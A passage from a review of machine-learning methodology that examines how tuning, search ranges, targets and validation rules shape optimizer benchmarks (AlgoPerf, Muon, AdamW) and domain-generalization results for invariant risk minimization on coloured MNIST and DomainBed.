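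| Task | Dataset | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify images | CIFAR-10 | VGG | Test error 7.65% with SGD, 9.60% with the best adaptive optimiser |
| Predict the next character | *War and Peace* | Two-layer LSTM | SGD best, the adaptive RMSProp close behind |
| Parse sentences | Penn Treebank | Two-layer LSTM with extra layers | F1 score 91.24 with SGD, 91.11 with Adam |
| Score candidate parses | Penn Treebank | Three-layer LSTM | SGD best, Adam worst |

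Every experiment was run five times. The 1.95-point gap on CIFAR-10 was about 18 standard errors, so variation between random seeds can't explain it.

They also constructed a two-class problem on which adaptive optimisers fail. The first input of every example is its label y, which is 1 or −1. The second and third inputs are always 1, and every other input is non-zero in only one training example. The adaptive optimisers give the first three inputs the same positive weight τ. The output for a new example is then τ(y + 2), which is positive for both labels, so the network puts every new example in the same class. SGD gives the first input enough weight to classify every new example correctly, unless positive examples are rare in the training data.

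The constructed problem proves that adaptive optimisers can generalise much worse than SGD, at least when ε is negligible. Wilson and colleagues also wrote that their experiments demonstrate that "adaptive methods are not advantageous for machine learning", which is a very broad conclusion to draw from one image dataset and two text datasets.

The bigger problem was that Wilson and colleagues tuned only the initial learning rate and how it decays, and left the other hyperparameters at their defaults. Choi and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with the original code. When they tuned only the initial learning rate, Adam and RMSProp again did worse. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimisers they compared reached nearly the same test error. In their own version of the experiment, tuning the learning rate schedule was enough to remove the difference.

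The 2017 result was therefore correct for Adam with its default ε, but it did not hold for a fully tuned Adam, even on the same dataset and architecture. This is mainly a failure of internal validity. All four tasks favoured SGD, but the limited tuning could have biased them all in that direction, so their agreement was not strong evidence that the result was general. Adding a fifth dataset with the same tuning would not have revealed the problem.

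Choi and colleagues also found that CIFAR-10 can fail to show differences between optimisers. With a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, all six optimisers they tried reached similar accuracy at similar speed. With a Transformer trained on a large collection of text, Adam needed 60% as many steps as momentum to reach the target, and 25% as many as SGD needed to reach its own final result. Someone who tuned everything properly but tested only on CIFAR-10 could have concluded that the choice of optimiser hardly matters.

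### How tuning decides a comparison

Trying more settings for one optimiser than for another is enough to make it look better. Suppose optimisers A and B are equally good, and the accuracy of a random setting follows the same normal distribution for both, with a standard deviation of one point. We try 50 settings for A and 5 for B and report the best of each. Each of the 55 settings is equally likely to be the best, so A wins with probability 50/55, or 91%. Its expected lead is about 1.1 points. Rerunning the two chosen settings with new seeds would confirm the lead, because A's chosen setting is better than B's.

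Searching the same range of learning rates for two optimisers can be unfair. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the best initial learning rate was 0.5 for SGD and 0.0003 for Adam, which differ by a factor of more than 1,600. A narrow range that suits one would exclude every good setting for the other.

Many papers on new optimisers for language models compare them with an AdamW baseline whose learning rate comes from the published GPT-3 recipe. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned only that learning rate for a model with 100 million parameters and made AdamW up to twice as fast. A poorly tuned baseline could therefore account for much of the twofold speedup over AdamW claimed for several new optimisers.

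An equal tuning budget can still produce a suspicious result. In *Fast Optimizer Benchmark*, Blauth, Bürger and colleagues (2024) gave each optimiser 250 tuning trials per task. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, SGD and AdamW both reached about 77% accuracy. On Cora, a small dataset of linked scientific papers, AdamW reached 81% and SGD only 14%, which is what guessing would give with Cora's seven classes. SGD may have real difficulty training that network, or the search range may have contained no workable setting for it.

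Small changes to a network can have as much effect as tuning. Dahl and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with AdamW and with Nesterov momentum, a variant that looks slightly ahead along its current path. They then changed the stride in the last block of layers (how far the filters move at each step) from two pixels to one. These are the test errors, in per cent:

| Optimiser | Usual stride | Changed stride |
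|---|---|---|
| Nesterov momentum | 3.76 | 7.26 |
| AdamW | 4.07 | 4.20 |
| Nesterov momentum with warmup | 3.80 | 3.78 |

Without warmup, Nesterov momentum has a lower error than AdamW on the original network but a much higher error on the modified one. The new stride makes the loss surface much more curved at the start of training, so large early steps become unstable. Warmup prevents this instability, and Nesterov momentum then has a lower error than AdamW on both networks. An author who left warmup out of the search could have reported either optimiser as the better one, depending on the stride, a detail few readers would notice.

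Dahl and colleagues also point out that architectures and optimisers develop together. Researchers who train with Adam keep the designs that Adam trains well, so a test on popular architectures favours Adam.

### AlgoPerf

To deal with these problems, Dahl and colleagues introduced a benchmark called AlgoPerf. Each of its workloads combines a dataset, a model, a loss function and a target score on validation data. An optimiser succeeds if it reaches the target within a time limit on fixed hardware, and faster is better. Training curves often cross, so comparing speeds requires a target. In one example, two runs of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet overtook each other several times, so which was faster depended on when training counted as finished.

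AlgoPerf has two sets of rules. Under one, entrants supply a range of hyperparameters and the organisers try several settings per workload. Under the other, which the organisers call self-tuning, each entry must use one fixed configuration on every workload, except that the batch size may vary. An entry may adjust its settings during training, but the time this takes counts towards its result.

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, autumn 2026) reports new self-tuning results for 13 submissions on nine workloads. For five of them, the table shows the time taken to reach the target as a fraction of the time limit. A dash means that the submission missed the target.

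| Workload | Schedule-Free AdamW | AdamW in effect | NAdamW baseline | Muon | AdEMAMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.53 | – |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.39 | – | 0.44 |
| Language modelling | – | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | – | – | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | – | – | – | – | – |
| Speech recognition, Conformer | 0.85 | 0.75 | – | – | – |
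| Speech recognition, DeepSpeech | 0.76 | – | – | – | – |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Translation | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.59 | – |
| **Overall score** | **0.57** | **0.52** | **0.45** | **0.42** | **0.25** |
| **Rank out of 13** | **1** | **2** | **4** | **6** | **12** |

The overall score rewards an entry for coming close to the fastest time on each workload and gives it nothing for a missed target.

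Schedule-Free AdamW came first, reaching six of the nine targets. It evaluates a running average of the weights instead of gradually lowering the learning rate, so users don't have to choose the training length in advance. It missed the language modelling target and both ImageNet targets. None of the 13 submissions reached the target for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

The second-placed entry was officially AdEMAMix, an optimiser that adds a second, much slower average of past gradients to AdamW. The entry phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, but the workloads last only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps. The slow average had almost no effect, so the entry was effectively a well-tuned AdamW.

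The entry in the last column used AdEMAMix as intended. It reached the language modelling target in 0.27 of the time limit, compared with 0.38 for the entry that was in effect AdamW and 0.43 for the baseline, NAdamW (AdamW with Nesterov momentum). It reached only three targets in all and ranked twelfth, but a paper that tested only language modelling could have presented it as a clear improvement.

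The ranking also depends on how strict the targets are. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 10% easier, AdEMAMix rose from twelfth to second, while the AdamW-like entry fell from second to seventh. Muon rose from sixth to fourth, and to first when the targets were 12% easier. Both AdEMAMix and Muon had narrowly missed several of the original targets. The relaxed rankings have a weakness too, because making a target 10% easier helps much more on some workloads than on others. The NAdamW baseline reached the easier target for predicting clicks in about 5% of its original time, but needed about 75% for language modelling. The strict ranking is more useful to someone who needs the highest accuracy, but someone who would accept slightly less has good reason to consider Muon.

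Entrants' choice of programming library, PyTorch or JAX, also affected the results. Only PyTorch entries reached a speech recognition target, and only JAX entries reached the target for the vision transformer. Compared with the JAX baseline, the PyTorch entries took about a quarter to a third as long per step on the Conformer speech model, but 1.7 to 1.9 times as long on the vision transformer. Differences in batch size may explain some of this. Still, the JAX version of the winning optimiser ranked fifth and reached a different set of targets, so part of each score reflects the library rather than the optimiser.

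Muon also had two entries. The PyTorch version came sixth and the JAX version tenth, with scores 0.139 apart. Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one factor at a time and found that 0.109 of this gap, almost four-fifths, came from hyperparameter tuning, 0.017 from dividing the work better between processors and 0.012 from the library.

### The retention rate

The self-tuning rules measure how well an optimiser does with one configuration, but many users would tune it for their own workload. Kasimbeg and colleagues compared the two situations by trying 100 configurations of each of four optimisers on all nine workloads. They measured speed as the time budget divided by the time to reach the target, so a speed of 2 means the run needed half the budget. For runs that ended before reaching the target, they estimated the total time needed and counted the speed as zero if it exceeded twice the budget.

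The retention rate compares two averages over the nine workloads:

retention rate = speed of the best single configuration / speed with the best configuration for each workload

| Optimiser | Best single configuration | Best for each workload | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.989 | 1.509 | 65.5% |
| DiLoCo | 0.786 | 1.279 | 61.4% |
| Muon | 0.927 | 1.973 | 47.0% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.583 | 1.403 | 41.5% |

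Muon's speed drops from 1.973 with separate tuning for each workload to 0.927 with one configuration for all of them, so it keeps 47% of its speed. NAdamW keeps 65.5%, dropping from 1.509 to 0.989. NAdamW is slightly faster than Muon with a single configuration, but Muon is about 31% faster with separate tuning. Which is better therefore depends on how much tuning the user can do.

A high retention rate does not by itself make an optimiser good. DiLoCo, which alternates a few dozen or more AdamW steps with one larger step, has a much higher retention rate than Muon but is slower in both columns.

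The retention rate also depends on the search range. Only 1% of DiLoCo's configurations failed by the study's standard, compared with 70% of NAdamW's, but much of DiLoCo's apparent robustness may come from a narrow range that already excluded the bad settings. The highest learning rate tried for DiLoCo was only about three times the lowest, while for NAdamW it was 500 times the lowest. The retention figures are probably also slightly too low, because choosing the best of 100 runs separately for each workload benefits more from lucky runs than choosing one configuration for all nine.

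A good configuration for one model may not suit another, even on the same dataset. The Conformer and DeepSpeech workloads use the same recordings, but their best learning rates for NAdamW hardly overlapped.

A short list of hyperparameter configurations can recover much of what a single configuration loses. Medapati, Kasimbeg and colleagues (2025), in *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters*, tried 200 NAdamW configurations on the eight workloads that AlgoPerf had at the time and chose five that complemented one another. They left out each workload in turn, built a list from the other seven and tried it on the one left out. The lists reached the target on seven of the eight left-out workloads. When each method had five trials, the lists also did better than simple sweeps of the learning rate and weight decay and a standard automatic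 tuning tool.

This is better evidence about new workloads than the self-tuning leaderboard, where entrants know all nine workloads in advance and can choose a configuration that suits them. It also makes comparisons fairer, because an author can give a new optimiser and the NAdamW baseline five trials each without inventing a search range for the baseline.

### Language models and the length of training

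Two studies from 2025 each compared about a dozen optimisers for training language models. Wen and colleagues used models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned hyperparameters one at a time, repeating the cycle until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. This took too much compute for the largest models, so they predicted most of the settings for those models from the smaller ones. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters.

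Wen and colleagues measured speedup by the amount of text needed to reach a given loss. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens to reach the loss another optimiser reaches with 10 billion, the speedup is 1.3. No optimiser exceeded a speedup of 1.4 over a well-tuned AdamW. The fastest were Muon, SOAP and Kron, which treat the weights of a layer as a matrix instead of rescaling each weight separately. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup of Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1, and Muon no longer scored higher than AdamW on ordinary language tests, averaging 67.0% over ten tests compared with 67.2% for AdamW.

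The best optimiser also changed with the length of training. A common guideline for training language models is about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Muon was best at one to four times that amount, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times. At 16 times, SOAP also beat Muon at both model sizes tested. Wen and colleagues suggest that SOAP and Kron benefit from keeping a running average of squared gradients, as Adam does, and that this helps more in long runs, but they did not test this explanation separately.

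Semenov and colleagues found similar changes. With small batches and a model of 124 million parameters, a version of Muon was best after one billion tokens, but in longer runs AdEMAMix was best and AdamW rose to second. With 720 million parameters, SOAP did better than AdamW in runs up to the usual length and worse in longer ones.

Tuning may explain some of these changes. Semenov and colleagues first tuned each optimiser on short runs and kept the same settings for longer ones, which penalises any optimiser whose best settings depend on training length. When they retuned the 124-million-parameter models for runs of 16.8 billion tokens and then doubled the length, the ranking stayed the same. Wen and colleagues tuned separately for each length on their smaller models and still saw Muon lose its lead, so length seems to affect that comparison.

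The studies disagree about Muon and MARS, an optimiser that reduces noise in the gradients. Muon did better in Wen and colleagues' study, and MARS did better in Semenov and colleagues' study. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to batch size. They used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of about 16,000 to 131,000 tokens, where gradients are noisy and MARS should help most. Batch size can't explain Semenov and colleagues' results for 720-million-parameter models, which used batches of about a million tokens. For those, Wen and colleagues point to the study's lower learning rates. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has yet tested them by running the two protocols side by side.

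Both studies used similar architectures and English web text, so even from 2,900 models we can learn little about other kinds of network. For example, AdEMAMix had strong results in the study by Semenov and colleagues. Those results agree with its fast time on AlgoPerf's language modelling workload, but we would not have predicted its twelfth place overall from them.

### Muon's path from speed contests to large models

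Muon seems to be a counterexample to the warning about small datasets. It set a speed record on CIFAR-10, and developers of large language models later adopted it.

For each weight matrix, Muon keeps a matrix M of averaged gradients and replaces it with

O = M(MᵀM)^(−1/2)

Muon then moves the weights by −ηO. Multiplying by M stretches some directions more than others, whereas multiplying by O scales them all equally. If M has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, O has 1 and 1. Adam evens out step sizes across individual weights, while Muon evens them out across the directions of a whole matrix. Computing O exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few matrix multiplications. Layers that aren't suited to this, such as the one that turns tokens into vectors, still use AdamW.

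According to Muon's page on PyPI, the Python package index, the optimiser cut the record for reaching 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on an A100 processor. It also improved the speed record for training a model to match the small version of GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 1.35. A blog post by varunneal traces Muon's development to the GPT-2 contest, known as the Modded NanoGPT speedrun, and adds that the developers of the Chinese language models Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 later used it.

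Muon's developers had a small language model to test it on from early on, and the CIFAR-10 record was at most part of the evidence, so Muon is not a clear case of a method that went straight from small images to large language models. The record is also weak evidence of how Muon performs on larger image datasets, since the higher-ranked Muon entry in AlgoPerf missed both ImageNet targets and the other reached only the vision transformer target.

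The speed contests probably also helped because their baseline is the current record, which other people have already tried hard to improve, so a new optimiser can't win just because its author neglected the baseline. Keller Jordan, Muon's lead author, distrusts papers full of good-looking results for this kind of reason and says, "I only trust speedruns." But a speedrun has a fixed task and a short training time, and Muon's advantage over SOAP disappears in long runs.

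Muon's design also gave it a reasonable chance of working elsewhere. It relies on most of a network's weights belonging to matrices, which is true of Transformers and, after some rearrangement, of convolutional networks. A trick based on the size or colours of CIFAR-10 images could not have been used on text.

Muon still had to change before it worked well at larger scale. The original version applied no weight decay to most of its matrices. Semenov and colleagues found that adding weight decay greatly improved results at all three model sizes they compared, and that the original got worse relative to other optimisers as models grew. Kimi K2 used a further variant called MuonClip.

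According to Muon's GitHub page, someone who replaces a tuned AdamW with Muon should need to tune only the learning rate. This is compatible with the low retention rate in AlgoPerf, because such a user already has good AdamW settings for that workload. Moving Muon to a new kind of workload without tuning is much riskier.

Kimi K2 shows that a version of Muon can train a very large language model, but not how much better Muon is than AdamW at that size. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to 16 of their runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with seven billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. This model would be almost six times the size of their largest, so the prediction is quite uncertain. Training one model of that size with each optimiser, after equal tuning, would test it directly.

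## Methods for distribution shift: from coloured digits to natural images

Muon's developers used CIFAR-10 because it was a convenient existing benchmark. Some researchers instead build a small dataset to illustrate the problem their method is meant to solve. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits to show how ordinary training can fail under distribution shift, when the test data come from a different source than the training data.

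"Invariant Risk Minimization" introduces the problem using the example of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can therefore do well in training by recognising landscapes, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. The link between background and label is a spurious correlation, meaning one we don't expect to hold elsewhere.

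Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to find features whose relation to the label stays the same everywhere. It needs training data from several known environments, such as different countries. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% do in another's, the difference is a clue that the background is unreliable. Pooling and shuffling the data, as MNIST's makers did with their two groups of writers, destroys such clues.

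### The objective

IRM splits a network into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. If Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w is the best classifier on Φ in every training environment

Green backgrounds don't meet this condition, because the best classifier should trust them more in the country where 90% of cows stand on grass.

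The condition is hard to enforce directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. Their practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier as multiplication by 1:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The slope is zero when making all the network's outputs either more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment. The hyperparameter λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0, IRM becomes empirical risk minimisation, which is ordinary training on the pooled data.

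### Colour against shape

To make coloured MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues put the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They coloured each digit red or green according to its final label, then swapped the colour for 20% of the images in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

A classifier that uses only colour is therefore right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, or 85% on average, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. A classifier that recognises every shape perfectly is right whenever the label was not flipped, which is 75% of the time in all three environments.

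In training, using both colour and shape is no better than using colour alone, because the best rule is to follow colour whenever the two disagree. In the first environment, colour is right and shape wrong for 20% of the images (0.8 × 0.25), while shape is right and colour wrong for 15% (0.2 × 0.75). In the second, the figures are 22.5% and 7.5%.

| Classifier | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
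|---|---|---|
| Colour only, calculated | 85 | 10 |
| Shape only, calculated | 75 | 75 |
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The network trained in the ordinary way relied mostly on colour. Its training accuracy also exceeded the 85% limit, so it probably memorised some training labels. The network trained with IRM did much better on the test data, with accuracy within about six percentage points of a network trained without colour.

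The penalty favours shape because shape predicts the label equally well in both environments. A colour-only network trained on the pooled data will be 85% confident in each answer, which is too confident in the first environment and not confident enough in the second. With the usual logistic loss, its penalty is about 0.015λ. A shape-only network can be 75% confident and right 75% of the time in both environments, so its penalty is zero. Its loss summed over both environments is higher, at 1.12 compared with 0.85 for the colour network, so the objective is lower for the shape network only once λ exceeds about 19.

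In practice, the method needed a much larger λ and careful tuning. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original experiment used a λ of about 91,257, chosen along with the other settings by a random search of 50 trials. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent version, exceeded 60% at test only after its developer tried many hyperparameters and tricks, and the developer found that training could be quite unstable from seed to seed. When the penalty was too strong, the network gave the same output for every image and stayed at 50% accuracy. A constant output of zero also has no penalty, so once training reaches it, there is little to move the network away.

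### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, later tested it on a wider range of data. Their paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets, each divided into several domains (another word for environments). They trained on all but one domain, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. The first version of the paper compared nine algorithms, and the final version (2021) covered fourteen algorithms and 58,000 networks.

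The study tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per algorithm for each test domain, so no method could win through extra tuning. It repeated the whole experiment three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits. For the five natural datasets, it fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

The table shows average test accuracy, in per cent, for ordinary training, IRM and CORAL. CORAL, which makes the means and covariances of a network's features match across domains, had the highest overall average.

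| Dataset | Domains | Images | Ordinary training | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | three relations between colour and label | 70,000 | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | six angles | 70,000 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 98.0 |
| VLCS | four photograph collections | 10,729 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 78.8 |
| PACS | art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 9,991 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 86.2 |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 15,588 | 66.5 | 64.3 | 68.7 |
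| Terra Incognita | four camera trap locations | 24,788 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| DomainNet | six styles | 586,575 | 40.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 |
| **Average** | | | **66.6** | **65.4** | **67.5** |

Ordinary training matched the specialised methods on average. IRM was 1.2 points behind, but 1.0 of those points came from DomainNet alone. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 improved ordinary training by about five points on average over the five natural datasets, where CORAL led ordinary training by only 1.3 points. Some earlier papers had used the smaller network, which is one reason ordinary training with the larger one beat many of their published scores. Architecture doesn't explain every difference, since RSC's published score on PACS was 87.8%, also with a ResNet-50, but it reached only 85.2% in DomainBed.

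Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. This is true of the results above, but their table shows CORAL ahead by 1.8 points (65.0% to 63.2%) under another rule for choosing hyperparameters. They found none of the improvements statistically significant, though with three repetitions a real gain of a point or two would be easy to miss. CORAL was also ahead by 2.0 to 2.8 points on Office-Home under all three rules. The evidence against a large general advantage is strong, but it doesn't show that every method is useless on every dataset.

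### Choosing hyperparameters without test data

IRM scored 66.9% in the original coloured MNIST experiment, but only 10.2% in DomainBed when the domain with reversed colours was the test domain. Much of the difference comes from how researchers choose hyperparameters such as λ. Normally they would use validation data that resemble the test data, but here the test distribution is supposed to be unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

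- **Training-domain validation** selects the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains on all but one of the training domains, tests on that one, and selects the settings with the best average.
- **Test-domain validation** selects the network with the highest accuracy on labelled images from the test domain. They call this an oracle, because a real user would not have those labels.

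These are the accuracies, in per cent, on the domain with reversed colours:

| Rule | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 10.0 | 23.1 |
| Test-domain validation (oracle) | 28.7 | 58.5 |

The first row follows from the earlier arithmetic. On images from the training domains, a colour network scores about 85% and a shape network at most 75%, so the rule would reject a perfect shape network even if one of the 20 settings produced it.

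Holding out a training domain for selection doesn't help, because colour predicts the label well in both training domains. It also leaves IRM with only one domain to train on during selection, so its penalty has no second domain to compare. The 23.1% has a standard error of 10.7 points, which is consistent with two repetitions near 10% and one near 49%, where 49% is about what guessing would give. IRM has a clear advantage only with oracle selection.

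Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete. Their argument is convincing because λ determines whether IRM behaves like ordinary training, and every rule for choosing λ relies on an assumption about the test data. Training-domain validation relies on the test data resembling the training data, an assumption IRM is meant to avoid.

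The same problem affects hyperparameters other than λ. *When the Preconditioning Exponent Turns Negative* (2026) studies an exponent that controls how an optimiser rescales gradients. In one case, an exponent of 0.15 did best on validation data from the training environment, but −0.20 gave the best average accuracy across other environments and −0.30 gave the best worst-case accuracy. Training-domain validation is still common, however. For example, *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses it, following the DomainBed procedure on the five natural datasets.

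A poor selection rule explains IRM's failure on coloured MNIST, but not its results on natural images. With oracle selection, IRM still trailed ordinary training on all five natural datasets, by 0.7 points on VLCS and 13.3 on DomainNet. In the 2020 version, IRM had a higher oracle average than ordinary training (69.2% against 68.9%), but only because it led by 11.7 points on coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets, it was 1.8 points behind on average.

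### How many environments IRM needs

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a linear form of IRM finds the stable features if there are enough training environments and they differ sufficiently. They could not prove a similar result for non-linear networks, though two environments were often enough in their experiments.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when IRM succeeds in a simple model. Each example has some stable features, whose relation to the label is fixed, and d unstable features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. If the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, linear IRM finds the ideal classifier when there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, it relies partly on the unstable features, and a classifier that uses only unstable features can even have a lower training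 loss than the ideal one.

Coloured MNIST has two training environments and one unstable feature, so it has enough environments to satisfy this limit, although it doesn't fit the model exactly. PACS leaves three domains for training, while backgrounds, lighting and drawing styles can vary in many more than three ways. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from every environment, so collecting more images from the same environments would not help.

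For non-linear networks, they prove that a classifier can nearly satisfy the IRMv1 objective and behave almost perfectly in training, yet be wrong on almost every example when the correlations reverse. The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training will produce one. Training evidently did not produce one in Arjovsky and colleagues' experiments on coloured MNIST.

IRM can also fail on problems very close to the original coloured MNIST. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes versions in which colour rather than shape has the stable relation to the label, and IRMv1 fails most clearly on these. The paper's abstract attributes such failures to a significant gap between IRMv1 and the full objective. IRMv1 checks only whether scaling all outputs by one factor would help, a much weaker condition than requiring the same best classifier in every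 environment. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original IRM code on another modified coloured MNIST, divided into environments in two ways. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either division, while a network trained on grey images worked perfectly. Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM's performance can fall dramatically when the spurious correlation is very strong.

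### Whether natural datasets pose the same problem

In IRM's defence, coloured MNIST shows that a spurious correlation can make ordinary training fail badly, and that comparing environments can repair much of the damage under stated assumptions. Poor results on datasets that don't satisfy those assumptions can't refute this.

Most of DomainBed probably doesn't satisfy them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that coloured MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the domain changes the relation between image and label. In the others, it mainly changes what the images look like. A sketch of a giraffe is still labelled as a giraffe, and knowing that a picture is a sketch does little to help predict which animal it shows. *Spawrious* (2023) and *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) make the same distinction between changes of style and spurious correlations. Arjovsky and colleagues had anticipated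 the result in the imagined conversation that ends their paper, where two students conclude that ordinary training has a good chance of success when people label images in the same way everywhere.

This defence is harder to make for Terra Incognita. The dataset comes from the paper that Arjovsky and colleagues cite for the cows and camels example, and its cameras stay in fixed places, so the background probably is correlated with which animals appear. IRM scored 1.5 points above ordinary training there with training-domain validation, a difference of less than one standard error, and 2.5 points below it with the oracle.

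A more direct test is to add a spurious correlation to realistic data, as *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) did with medical data. The specialised methods significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the correlation was so extreme that ordinary training did worse than chance at test. Even then, they recovered only a small part of the lost performance and remained far below a model trained without the added correlation.

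*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) offers a possible reason. It separates four sources of error: the network may fit its training data poorly, its features may not separate the test classes, the training and test features may not line up, or the best classifier may differ between domains. IRM's condition directly addresses only the last. That source of error is nearly the whole problem in coloured MNIST, since a small network recognises the shapes easily.

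### Large pretrained models

Since 2021, papers have reported gains over ordinary training from new algorithms, but many of these gains are no larger than the gain from running the baseline better. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 83.8% for ordinary training on PACS, 81.1% for IRM and 86.4% for SAGM, a newer method. SAGM's lead of 2.6 points is smaller than the 4.2-point gain that *What's in a Latent?* (2025) reports for ERM++. ERM++ is ordinary training with better use of the data and better selection and regularisation of the weights.

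Published scores can also exaggerate a gain. On Terra Incognita, the original papers report 56.4% for IB-ERM, a 2021 modification of ordinary training, and 46.1% for ordinary training. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports 50.3% and 49.0% from its own runs of the two methods, which reduces IB-ERM's lead from 10.3 points to 1.3.

A model pretrained on web images has probably already seen cartoons and sketches. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that such leakage often compromises tests of models like CLIP. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) addresses this by dividing the images in five DomainBed datasets into those that fit a model's pretraining well and those that don't, so that researchers can score the two groups separately.

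Strong pretraining also leaves less room for an algorithm to help. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three DomainBed datasets when the pretrained network stays fixed. When the whole network was fine-tuned on PACS and tested on photographs, the paper's method scored 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photographs are the domain closest to ImageNet, so this result doesn't show that the gains would also vanish on sketches.

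Some recent work no longer tries to remove information about the domain. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* argues that forcing a pretrained model to ignore this information could make it lose useful features. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) instead gives the classifier a description of the domain, such as "a pencil sketch". This usually improved results on PACS with CLIP and two generations of DINO models, but the gain was marginal or levelled off for the largest ones. One configuration averaged 98.6%, so such models have little room left to improve on PACS.

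*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies for the claim that no current algorithm has shown a significant improvement over ordinary training. Its own experiments test ten methods for a related problem, predicting a model's accuracy on new data without labels, using 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. The methods mostly did well on artificially corrupted images, which earlier papers had used most often, but generally failed on natural shifts.

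*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) adapts the idea behind IRM to language models, using it to train one model on another's reasoning. The paper notes that earlier methods of this kind were designed mainly for classifying images or tables. Results on coloured MNIST and DomainBed cannot show whether the idea works for generating text.

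## What small datasets are good for

Coloured MNIST makes one failure of ordinary training easy to understand, though it is a poor guide to which method works best on photographs. Grosse (2014) argues in *Which research results will generalize?* that small datasets in general are useful for this kind of understanding.

Grosse expects results of the form "algorithm A works better than algorithm B" to generalise poorly, because datasets differ in size, noise and complexity, and the available computers change. He makes an exception for a few patterns that hold across many benchmarks, such as the advantage of ensembles over single classifiers. He thinks knowledge of trade-offs lasts longer than most such comparisons. For example, dropout reduces overfitting but makes the gradients noisier, so someone moving to a much larger dataset, where overfitting is less of a worry, can expect dropout to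 help less, even if nobody has tried it there. Grosse supports his view with examples rather than a systematic count, but rankings of optimisers and pruning methods have since proved unstable, which fits his view well.

To learn why a method works, researchers have to vary one factor at a time, which takes many more runs than just using the method. On the hardest benchmarks a run can take days, so authors typically compare their final score with published scores from completely different systems. Grosse once worked with Joseph Lim on detecting objects in photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset. When they switched to another software package for training their support vector machines, performance dropped sharply, even though both packages minimised the same convex function and should have been interchangeable. Lim took a week to trace the drop to the packages' different stopping rules.

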